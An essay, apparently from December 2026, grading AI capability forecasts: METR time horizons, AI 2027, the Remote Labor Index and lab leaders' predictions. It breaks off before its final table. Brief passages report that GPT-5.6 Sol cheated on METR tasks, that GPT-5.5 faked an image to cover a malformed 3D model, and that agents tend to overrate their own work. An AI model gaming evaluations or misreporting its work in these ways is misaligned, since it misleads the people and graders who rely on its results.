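The experts' forecast for 2026 was far too low, even though exact scores on so few problems are unreliable. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average will get five or more out of 15 about one time in 20, and a lucky score is more likely when several labs are trying. But Todd reports that the best score had reached 53% by the end of 2025. If that set also had 15 problems, the model solved eight, which a model with a true rate of 14% would do less than once in 2,000 tries.

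The panel also underestimated how much people would use AI at work. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

In spring 2026, panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would achieve by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was then 1.5 hours, so the experts expected it to double about every seven months, close to its average pace since 2019. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The record had risen most of the way to the experts' median forecast with more than seven months of the year left.

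The horizon has probably grown a lot since then. METR published its latest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The working week is presumably the 50% horizon, not the 80% horizon that the panel forecast.

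*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the 80% horizon indirectly, by extrapolating from models' scores on other benchmarks. The estimates are roughly nine hours for an OpenAI model and six for a Google one. Doubling every 3.6 months from 1.5 hours in April would give a similar figure, about seven and a half hours by the end of December. On this evidence, Todd's forecast of six hours looks much more accurate than the panel's median.

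If these estimates are right, AI is close to an 80% success rate on eight-hour tasks. In the spring, the median expert gave AI a 50% chance of reaching that rate by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave it a 50% chance by 2028.

### Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour horizon

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The record at the time was 4 hours and 49 minutes, set by Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. At that rate, the record would reach somewhat under 20 hours by December. Progress seemed to have sped up recently, so Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

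Seven weeks later Cotra gave up on this forecast. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. METR then had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. With ten months of progress still to come, Cotra no longer thought it plausible that AI would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

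METR's measurement of Opus 4.6, a model from February, was very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which contains Cotra's entire range for December. The two ranges are hard to compare directly because Cotra's is a 60% interval. If the measurement error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the top of a 60% interval for Opus 4.6 would be about three times the bottom, compared with 2.7 times for Cotra's forecast. Cotra's range should have been considerably wider, because it was a forecast of a reported figure and needed to cover measurement error as well as uncertainty about future progress.

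The error bars are wide because METR had few long tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also hard to measure because it cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if METR excluded them, and more than 270 hours if METR counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. A forecast of 24 hours would be more than double the first figure but far below the other two.

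The human task times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for differences between the people who attempted each task. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so it is safer to forecast the horizon's growth rate than its length.

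Even the growth rate can mislead, because some doublings are easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

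A working week is about 40 hours, which is well above Cotra's January median, at roughly the 80th percentile, and well below the March figure of 100 hours. At the current rate, growing from 40 hours to 100 would take nearly five months. The January forecast was too low, but the March revision now looks too high. The comparison is rough because METR has since added much longer tasks, and most of the human times for its new collection are estimates. After o3, people's FrontierMath forecasts also went from too low to slightly too high. In both cases, forecasters were right to raise their forecasts after one impressive model, but they raised them too far.

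Cotra had also listed ten tasks in January, giving five of them about an 80% chance of being within AI's abilities by the end of 2026 and the other five about 20%. In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) reported on all ten:

| Area | Task with an 80% chance | By mid-August | Task with a 20% chance | By mid-August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
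| Organising | Arrange a child's birthday party | Unclear | Arrange a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Nearly | Make a film good enough for a festival | Not done |
| Making games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a text game as good as a named favourite | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Arguably done |

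Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than forecast. This conclusion depends more on how far AI had gone beyond the mathematics milestones than on the number of tasks completed. In a couple of months, AI had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. The forecasts add up to five completed tasks by the end of the year, so a steady pace would have produced three after 60% of the time had passed. AI had clearly done two and arguably done four, so the count alone doesn't show the speedup. The journal paper is only "arguably done" because several people doubted that AI could explain its results well enough to write one.

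Two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, helped to grade the tasks. Fable had a potential conflict of interest because its own performance was part of the evidence. The two models' assessments differed on the birthday party task. Fable's was that some AI had probably organised a party without anybody documenting it, but Cotra leaned towards Sol's assessment that none had.

### How fast is AI moving compared with *AI 2027*?

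In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might progress from 2025 to the end of 2027. In the scenario, AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent within that time. It includes many numerical predictions, so the project could check the scenario against events.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares actual progress with predicted progress using a pace-of-progress ratio, which is 1 if AI is advancing at the predicted speed and 2 if it is advancing twice as fast. Suppose a scenario has a benchmark score rising steadily from 40% to 60% over a year, but the real score after a year is 53%. The score has risen 13 points instead of 20, so the ratio is 13/20 = 0.65. The scenario had reached 53% after about eight months, so eight months of predicted progress took a year.

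Company valuations don't grow in a straight line, so it is easier to compare the predicted and actual times to reach a given value. The scenario had a leading AI company worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI, then worth $300 billion, reached that value in October, about six months after publication. The predicted time was therefore roughly one-third of the actual time.

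In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. By July, with more data, their preliminary figure was about 75%. The average hides large differences:

- SWE-bench Verified was far behind. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and it reached 74.5%.
- The growth of computing power was mostly on pace, though the largest single training run may not have grown since February 2025.
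- OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion.

By September 2026, actual revenue was much further ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the scenario's leading company.

The same ratio averages 1.2 for AI Digest's median forecasts for 2025, measured from the scores before o3. It is 0.8 for SWE-bench Verified, 1.0 for FrontierMath, 1.1 for RE-Bench, 1.4 for OSWorld and 1.7 for Cybench. On average, progress on these benchmarks was somewhat faster than AI Digest's respondents expected, while progress on *AI 2027*'s measures was slower than in the scenario.

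This doesn't make *AI 2027* a bad forecast. Todd points out that it showed the outcome its authors thought most likely (their mode), which came earlier than their median. They should therefore have expected reality to lag behind the scenario more often than not. A ratio of 0.65 or 0.75 may be close to what their full range of beliefs implied.

### Grading your own scenario

Lifland and Kokotajlo helped to write the scenario they were grading, and their results depend on several choices. The 65% is an average over categories of prediction, which ranges from 58% to 66% depending on the method. Across individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. They thought using individual predictions was the worse approach and reported the less flattering figure, which counts in their favour. But someone who wanted to show that the scenario was nearly on schedule could have reported 84%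 from the same data.

The result for the time horizon forecast depends heavily on which version of it is graded. The graph that accompanied *AI 2027* contained an error, and its curve rose faster than the authors' model implied. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that real progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central forecast from the model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph. The model is the better guide to what the authors believed, but readers saw the graph, and an independent grader might reasonably have scored only that.

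They also graded the scenario as behind on how much AI speeds up AI research, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of what the speed-up had been at the start of 2025. Revising the starting point after the fact can change a grade without any new information about the outcome, though in this case it made the scenario look worse.

Verbal predictions leave graders more room to be generous. The scenario said coding agents would increasingly take instructions through workplace chat apps such as Slack and Teams and make substantial changes on their own. The authors judged this "fairly accurate" because people were using agents more autonomously, though they did not think there had been much use through Slack or Teams. A critic could have marked that half of the prediction wrong. The authors say most of the scenario's verbal predictions are on pace, but this is weaker evidence than the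 numerical grades, which anyone can check in their public spreadsheet.

Forecasters can reduce this problem by having someone else decide how the questions resolve. AI Digest's survey did not fully do this, because Lifland both entered forecasts and decided how the questions resolved. For that reason, Lifland stayed anonymous on the leaderboard. Most of the questions had published numerical answers, which left less room for biased decisions.

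People outside the AI Futures Project have reached very different verdicts on the scenario. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers AI several months ahead of the scenario on the acceleration of AI research, the measure that the project had graded as behind in February. He relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The range is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

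Naam thinks *AI 2027* is far too optimistic. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam estimates that the companies' models have 80% time horizons of only about 16 and 9 minutes, respectively, on the work employees actually give them. The figures in *AI 2027* are more than 100 times higher. But those figures are forecasts for tasks like METR's, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and which METR describes as much "cleaner" than most paid work. Naam's comparison is therefore a poor test of those forecasts. It is much stronger evidence that a model can have a long time horizon on METR's tasks and still be unreliable at an ordinary job.

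## Can AI agents work as remote employees yet, as some predicted?

Scores on self-contained tasks are not enough to judge forecasts that AI will do whole jobs. The best-known of these forecasts are about the drop-in remote worker, an agent that can start work much as a new hire would. As of December 2026, no agent is known to do this across ordinary office work. But the best agent completes about 40% of a set of real freelance projects well enough for a paying client, up from 2.5% a year earlier.

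### Who predicted what, and when

In April 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, imagined an "AI office worker" that would take requests in ordinary language, but he gave no date. Leopold Aschenbrenner came closer to giving one. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay, on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter 2024, *AI Timelines and National Security*).

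The essay extrapolates from growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms. According to its abstract, reproduced in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), the computing power behind leading models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms add about as much again, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year. Buteau's *Situational Awareness Is the AI Acceleration Thesis in One Place* gives Aschenbrenner's best guess as about five orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and 2027, roughly the size of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Aschenbrenner compares that earlier jump to going from a preschooler to a smart high-schooler, so another might produce something like an expert. The forecast also assumes "unhobbling", which means turning a chatbot into an agent that can use tools and act on its own.

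Aschenbrenner's wording was cautious. In a passage that *Dynamic Layout* reproduces, the essay describes a move from a tool to "something that looks more like drop-in remote worker replacements". The 2027 date comes from a neighbouring claim, that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible", and Aschenbrenner gave no probability for either. People who discuss "drop-in remote workers by 2027" are combining the two claims, which is a fair reading but leaves a lot to interpretation.

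In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". A month later he described the eventual virtual co-worker as a fairly junior software engineer who could handle tasks of up to a couple of days, but would need a lot of supervision and be surprisingly bad at some things. By June he wrote that 2025 had already "seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work", which is a much easier milestone than changing what companies produce.

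*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, similarly described AIs that "function more like employees" in 2025, at least in coding and research. It also described consumer agents struggling to find users.

Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that models capable of automating any white-collar job were "near guaranteed" by 2027–2028, and again "near guaranteed" by the end of the decade. This is a much stronger claim than Altman's, which was only that some agents might start work.

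### What would count as success?

Some agents already pass the loosest test, which is whether a company can treat an agent as a new hire. The Star's *Meet the new AI coworker who won’t stop snitching to your boss* (2026) describes Junior, an "AI employee" that companies subscribe to. At Bota, a ten-person startup, Junior contributes to product development and contacts users about updates that came up in earlier sales calls. At OPTI, a Japanese tax technology company, it researches tax questions, monitors regulations and prepares work for the rest of the staff. OPTI's chief executive says the company onboards it carefully, limits what it can access and supervises its work.

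These accounts come from enthusiastic early customers. They make Junior sound like a new employee, but preparing work for colleagues is only part of most jobs. Nobody has reported that Junior does a particular person's former job as well as that person did.

In *I Think AGI Just Happened*, Miessler thinks the best definition of AGI is something you can install and then treat as a knowledge worker. This is a loose test, and Miessler is 85% sure that Claude Tag, an Anthropic product, already meets it. In Miessler's view, the breakthrough was integrating AI with workplace software, which required no new model.

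The Remote Labor Index applies a stricter test. It measures, at some expense, whether agents can complete projects that clients would pay for.

The strictest test is whether AI outperforms professionals in every occupation. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel uses a version of this test in its definition of AGI, which requires AI to beat top professionals at nearly all their non-physical tasks. The definition fixes the professionals' performance at its 2025 level, so the standard doesn't rise as people get better with AI's help.

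The experts' median date for AGI was 2050, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports 2047 for superforecasters. Both dates assume that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. Under the same assumption, experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, or about 20% without the assumption.

The panel's forecasts are the closest thing to an outside estimate that someone will eventually score, but they don't directly contradict Aschenbrenner. Companies could employ millions of drop-in workers that are as good as an average accountant but no use as lawyers, and AGI as the panel defines it would still not exist. Douglas's forecast is harder to reconcile with the panel's. Automating any white-collar job is nearly as demanding as meeting the panel's definition, yet Douglas was almost certain it would happen by 2030, while the typical expert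 gave a probability below 20%.

### Letting the forecaster be the judge

*Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* is a Manifold question, apparently written by Zvi Mowshowitz. It resolves to yes if the public knows by 24 December 2027 that someone has created something that "roughly equates" to the worker in Aschenbrenner's essay, even if it is only for internal use. Aschenbrenner's verdict on whether this happened is final, but the question's author decides if Aschenbrenner doesn't give one.

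In December 2024 the market stood at 61%, and traders were already unhappy with its terms. One trader pointed out that Aschenbrenner has a modest incentive to confirm the essay's predictions, and asked people betting on yes how their forecasts would change if Mowshowitz decided the outcome directly. One of them replied that their estimate would fall from about 60% to about 50%.

This trader thought there was a 50% chance that Mowshowitz would say no. If Aschenbrenner would say yes whenever Mowshowitz would, the extra ten points mean that the trader expected Aschenbrenner to say yes in one out of five of the cases where Mowshowitz would say no. This is one person's rough guess, but it means that the market price partly reflects how lenient traders expect Aschenbrenner to be.

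Aschenbrenner knows better than anyone what he meant by "something that looks more like" a remote worker, which is a good reason to ask him. But the phrase fits a wide range of systems, so the question would be hard to settle even if he answered honestly. Traders disagreed about whether a software engineer would be enough or whether the worker had to be general-purpose. Another asked whether the question required a demonstration, a service that companies could rent, or the replacement of half of all knowledge workers. Allowing internal systems makes the question even harder to settle, because outsiders would have to rely on a lab's description of its own agent.

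A better question would describe the work without mentioning who made the prediction. Taylor records a 2025 forecast by the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that comes close to this. Patel gave a median date of 2028 for an AI that can do the taxes of Patel's small business as well as a competent general manager could in a week. The AI has to track down receipts on different websites, email people who owe invoices, fill in the form and send it to the tax authority. One business is a small sample, but success is easy to picture, and most benchmarks leave out the hardest parts of the task.

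### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the most direct measure of whether agents can do paid remote work. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built it with Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the team collected 550 finished projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, and kept the 240 that were complete and good enough. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raised the averages to about 29 hours and $600.

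An agent receives the client's brief and any input files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators then decide whether the result meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's work did, and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. In the original tests, three evaluators judged each project and the majority decided.

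Scale Labs reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence of consistent judging if it comes from the early tests, when nearly every project failed, because two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. Consistency matters more now that many projects are good enough for evaluators to disagree about.

The work is varied. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes some of the public examples. One client wanted a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations of its features, which took the freelancer 60 hours. Another wanted an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments, which took 30 hours.

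The best score has risen quickly:

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last score comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%, so the newest result depends on a single model. With 240 projects, chance could easily move a score of 41% up or down by six points.

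The July score was provisional at first. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, US export controls interrupted the testing of Fable 5 after 218 of 240 projects. Even if it had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%.

Later agents also had more time, software and money. Brand and Burnham report that the first ones had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised their work and sent it back for revision. The budget had grown from $30 per project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it cost more to run.

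These changes must explain some of the rise, but probably not most of it. Claude Opus 4.5 had more time and software than the first agents and still scored under 4%. In July, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 6.3% and 8.3% under conditions similar to Fable 5's, but with a smaller budget.

It is reasonable to expect the index to rise above 80% before Aschenbrenner's deadline at the end of 2027. A straight line through the first and last scores reaches about 80% by November 2027. Progress on benchmarks often looks more like an S-curve, which makes it more natural to extrapolate the odds of success. These rose from 6 successes per 234 failures to 99 per 141, a 27-fold increase, and the same increase again would give a score of about 95% by the same date. Both estimates are crude because they rest on so few scores, and the remaining projects may be hard in ways that the first 99 were not.

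Human evaluations are a better basis for extrapolation than automated ones. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it until its scores for older models were roughly right, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom when its 3D model was malformed. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and look around, which is the kind of work that agents do poorly.

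The index also gives a reason to be careful with forecasts based on time horizons. METR's measure relies on longer tasks being harder for AI, which is true of its software tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates stay flat or rise slightly as projects get longer. An agent may take minutes to finish digital artwork that would take a person hours, but fail to transcribe a short piece of music. So a model that can complete a week-long programming task won't necessarily manage a short task in another line of work.

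### What a job involves beyond finished projects

The 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. The team left out work that requires talking to the client, such as customer service or tutoring, and work whose results take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results. It also left out physical work, which remote employees don't do.

Every project on the index begins with a complete brief. Brand and Burnham point out that people at work usually have to find out what the client or manager wants, ask questions and change course after feedback. Workers also have to find the right files among many irrelevant ones and remember the company's policies. Agents on the index do none of this. The index is more realistic for freelancers, who get less background than employees do, but the forecasts are about employees.

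The index also favours work that evaluators can see or hear, so it contains a lot of animation, design and 3D modelling. AI does these worse than text, which makes the index unusually hard in this respect. Paralegals and financial analysts mostly produce documents, so the index may understate how close agents are to matching them.

Brand and Burnham compare it with two benchmarks of office work. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing. In February 2026, experts judged the best model's work at least as good as a professional's on 74% of them. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, gives agents banking, consulting and corporate law tasks in a deliberately cluttered file system. The best score was 30%, even though its tasks take experts about two hours and GDPval's take seven. The tasks differ in other ways, and Mercor chose tasks that were hard for models,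 so clutter may not be the main reason for the gap. A model that had matched professionals on most of GDPval had not replaced them at work, and Brand and Burnham expected that people would still plan, delegate and check work even if models scored nearly perfectly on all three benchmarks.

No benchmark here tests whether an agent gets better at the job. A human hire who formats a report wrongly in the first week will usually remember the correction in the second. The agent starts each of the 240 projects from scratch, so an employer could learn little from even a perfect score about how well it would work after three months.

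### Work hours and employment

If large numbers of agents were working as employees, we should see signs of it in how people spend their working time. AI assisted with 5.7% of work at the end of 2025, more than the 4% the expert panel had expected. But the level of AI use when the panel made its forecast was so uncertain that this uncertainty could explain the whole difference.

To reach the panel's median forecast of 18% for 2030, the 2025 figure would have to grow by about 26% a year, which is modest compared with the growth in most AI statistics. Todd forecast 12% by 2027 and thinks that could still be on track. But all these figures cover work in which people use AI, so they include someone asking a chatbot to tidy up an email and might leave out an agent that did a whole job alone.

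Employment figures are closer to the question, but it is hard to tell what causes them to change. US companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm whose figures appear in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. This is a small part of the total, since US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. Companies also choose what reason to give. An executive might blame AI to avoid admitting that sales are weak, or avoid mentioning AI because customers and staff would object. The count also leaves out companies that hire fewer people because of AI but don't announce any cuts.

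Upwork is especially relevant here because the index's projects come from it. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang, who followed 49,610 freelancers and more than two million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. A freelancer's education, job history and ratings also became about 8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful.

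ChatGPT may well have caused this. If a chatbot helps a mediocre writer produce decent copy, clients have less reason to pay extra for a good one. But ChatGPT arrived as interest rates were rising and the pandemic boom in remote work was fading. Either could have affected writing and programming more than other freelance work.

*Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Spending on other work may still have fallen if clients moved money from tasks such as writing product descriptions to hiring people who can build things with AI. AI-related projects may also be inherently larger.

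All of this evidence is too early to reflect the newest agents. Siddiq and Zhang's data end in March 2026, when the best score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%. Their study covers what happened when people got chatbots, and it can't show what companies will do with an agent that completes two in five projects. Todd, writing in October, saw no large effect on employment or GDP so far, which is what most forecasters had expected. That counts against predictions of mass replacement by now, but is only weak evidence about 2027.

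### Does usefulness lag behind capability?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that how quickly AI has its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They expect capability to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor had put transformative effects on "the timescale of decades" (quoted by Taylor).

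The cost of unreliable work supports their view. Suppose a client tries an agent first and hires a freelancer whenever the agent fails. With a 41.3% success rate, this saves money only if running the agent and checking its work cost less than 41.3% of the freelancer's fee, or about $83 on the median $200 project. When the success rate was 2.5%, the break-even cost was $5, so hardly any client could have gained. Now some can, but the July tests allowed up to $150 per project for the leading AI model, and a client who has to inspect a 3D model could spend much of the saving on checking.

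An agent that reliably flagged its own failures would be far more useful at the same success rate, because people would only have to check the work it flagged. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to overrate their own work, so it added a second agent to criticise them.

Agents also need help from colleagues, who may not want to give it. Many people at OpenAI connect ChatGPT to their workplace chat. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that employees "really don't like" it when a coworker's ChatGPT asks them for help, even with work they would happily do if the coworker asked (quoted in Willison, 2026). If OpenAI has this problem, companies outside the AI industry, such as insurers, probably will too.

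The idea of a drop-in worker partly answers this kind of objection. Companies took a long time to reorganise around earlier technologies, but they already know how to take on a new employee. An agent that needed no more setup than a person could therefore spread much faster than software that requires new procedures. The long lag that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe may apply to agents that are nearly good enough but shorten once they are fully good enough. Agents that complete 41% of projects have not reached that point.

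The index's rapid rise seriously weakens the case that the lag will last because agents are bad at the work. Brand and Burnham reasonably expected the Remote Labor Index to take longer to master than the other two benchmarks, and its best score then rose tenfold in nine months. Poor quality and unfinished work were the most common reasons for failure in the first tests, and what remains of these problems may be mostly gone within another year or two.

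The obstacles the index leaves out are a better reason to expect delay. Nobody has shown comparable progress in agents that learn a company's habits or work out what a vague manager wants, perhaps because progress there is slow or because nobody has measured it. A company could also get most of the benefit without employing a digital worker, by splitting jobs between agents and people. One trader on the Manifold question expected something like this and bet on no for that reason. If it happens, AI could transform office work even if the prediction about drop-in workers fails.

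### Which predictions have failed, and which are still open

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a site that grades public predictions, marks as missed Altman's forecast for 2025 about AI agents joining the workforce and materially changing what companies produce. That seems right for the change in what companies produce, at least across the economy. Whether agents joined the workforce is more arguable, because coding agents were doing real work by the end of 2025. Altman had also said only that the forecast "may" come true.

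Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, said in 2025 that by the next year an AI would probably do any job on the other side of a screen better, faster and more cheaply than a person. With less than four weeks of 2026 left and the best agent failing most of the index's projects, that forecast has almost certainly failed too. The other main forecasts have longer to run:

| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
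|---|---|---|
| Altman: agents may join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Missed, though hedged |
| An anonymous commentator: the agent Manus will replace half of white-collar jobs in six months | 2025 | Failed |
| Mostaque: AI probably better, faster and cheaper at any screen-based job | End of 2026 | Almost certain to fail |
| Aschenbrenner: something like a drop-in remote worker | End of 2027 | Open |
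| Douglas: models able to automate any white-collar job, "near guaranteed" | 2027–2028, then 2030 | Open |
| Patel: AI does a small business's taxes from start to finish | 2028 (median) | Open |
| Ege Erdil, an AI researcher: about a 30% chance of full automation of remote work | 2035 | Open |
| Expert panel: AGI by its strict definition, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters (medians) | Open |

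Taylor warns that lists like this over-represent bold forecasts, because people who expect little to happen next year rarely say so memorably. The failed forecasts on this list show that some confident people were wrong, but they are weak evidence of whether Aschenbrenner will be wrong.

*How did Leopold do?* (2026), an interim review of Aschenbrenner's essay that an AI model largely carried out in March, identified revenue as the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had predicted an annual rate of $100 billion by the middle of 2026, and the best figure in March was $60 billion. By July OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion, though neither had alone. Revenue at that level shows that customers find AI useful, but not whether they are paying for workers or for tools.

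## Do people inside AI labs forecast better than outsiders?

We don't yet know whether people at AI companies forecast better than outsiders, because the two groups have rarely answered the same questions. People at AI companies, who made several of the predictions about remote employees, see new models months before release. That might help them predict what AI will soon do, but the dates they have given in public have mostly been too early. Outsiders have mostly expected benchmark scores to rise more slowly than they did.

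### AI writing 90% of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, according to Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026). He added that AI might be writing essentially all code within a year. AI Forecast Ledger grades the 90% claim as missed, and Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, calls it "false in the relevant sense".

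They are clearly right about programmers in general. In April 2025, Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella estimated that AI had written perhaps 20–30% of the code in the company's repositories. Microsoft sells an AI coding assistant and has a strong incentive to use it, so the share across all programmers can hardly have reached 90% five months later.

The verdict changes if we count only Anthropic's own code. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) notes that the claim later narrowed to code "at Anthropic", where Amodei said in October 2025 that it had already come true.

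| Whose code | September 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All programmers | Far below 90% | Unclear |
| Anthropic | About 90%, by Amodei's account | AI writes most of it |

Amodei's original sentence didn't mention Anthropic, and a foreign policy audience would have taken it to be about programmers everywhere. The forecast therefore failed, and narrowing it to Anthropic after the deadline doesn't change that. But if Amodei's account is accurate, he was roughly right about what AI could do and wrong about how quickly other companies would use it. People who work at the company with the most advanced tools could easily make this mistake.

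Taylor also objects to counting lines of code. Suppose a team writes 100 lines a day, and an AI adds 900 lines of tests that nobody would otherwise have written. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the team does as much work as before.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a more careful forecast in April 2025. He guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's coding-agent projects, and he specified that he wasn't counting autocomplete. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so his forecast has probably come true.

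### Forecasts of human-level AI

Elon Musk's forecasts have a worse record. In 2024 he said that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025. In 2025 he said that superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and would arrive the next year "for sure". He became more confident after a year in which AI had not come close to the milestone. AI can now prove theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove, but the best agent still fails most of a set of projects that human freelancers completed.

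Anthropic's forecast is harder to grade. In March 2025 the company told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, and described four abilities:

- Intellectual ability to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. AI has reached this level in mathematics, but nobody has shown it in most other fields.
- Use of every computer interface that a person doing digital work can use. The freelance results suggest that agents still have trouble with many of them.
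- Independent work on tasks lasting hours, days or even weeks. AI can now complete software tasks of about a working week roughly half the time.
- An ability to "interface with the physical world", which is too vague to grade.

AI probably won't have all four abilities by early 2027. Still, Anthropic expected far more progress by now than most outsiders did, and much of that progress has happened.

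In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. The September deadline has passed, but "intern" is too vague to settle whether OpenAI met it. APPSO, a Chinese technology outlet, reports in *留给人类的时间不多了* (2026) that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed unaided rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Needing help with about half of their assignments would not be unusual for a human intern, but interns also learn on the job, which these figures don't measure.

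These and other dated forecasts by lab insiders stand as follows:

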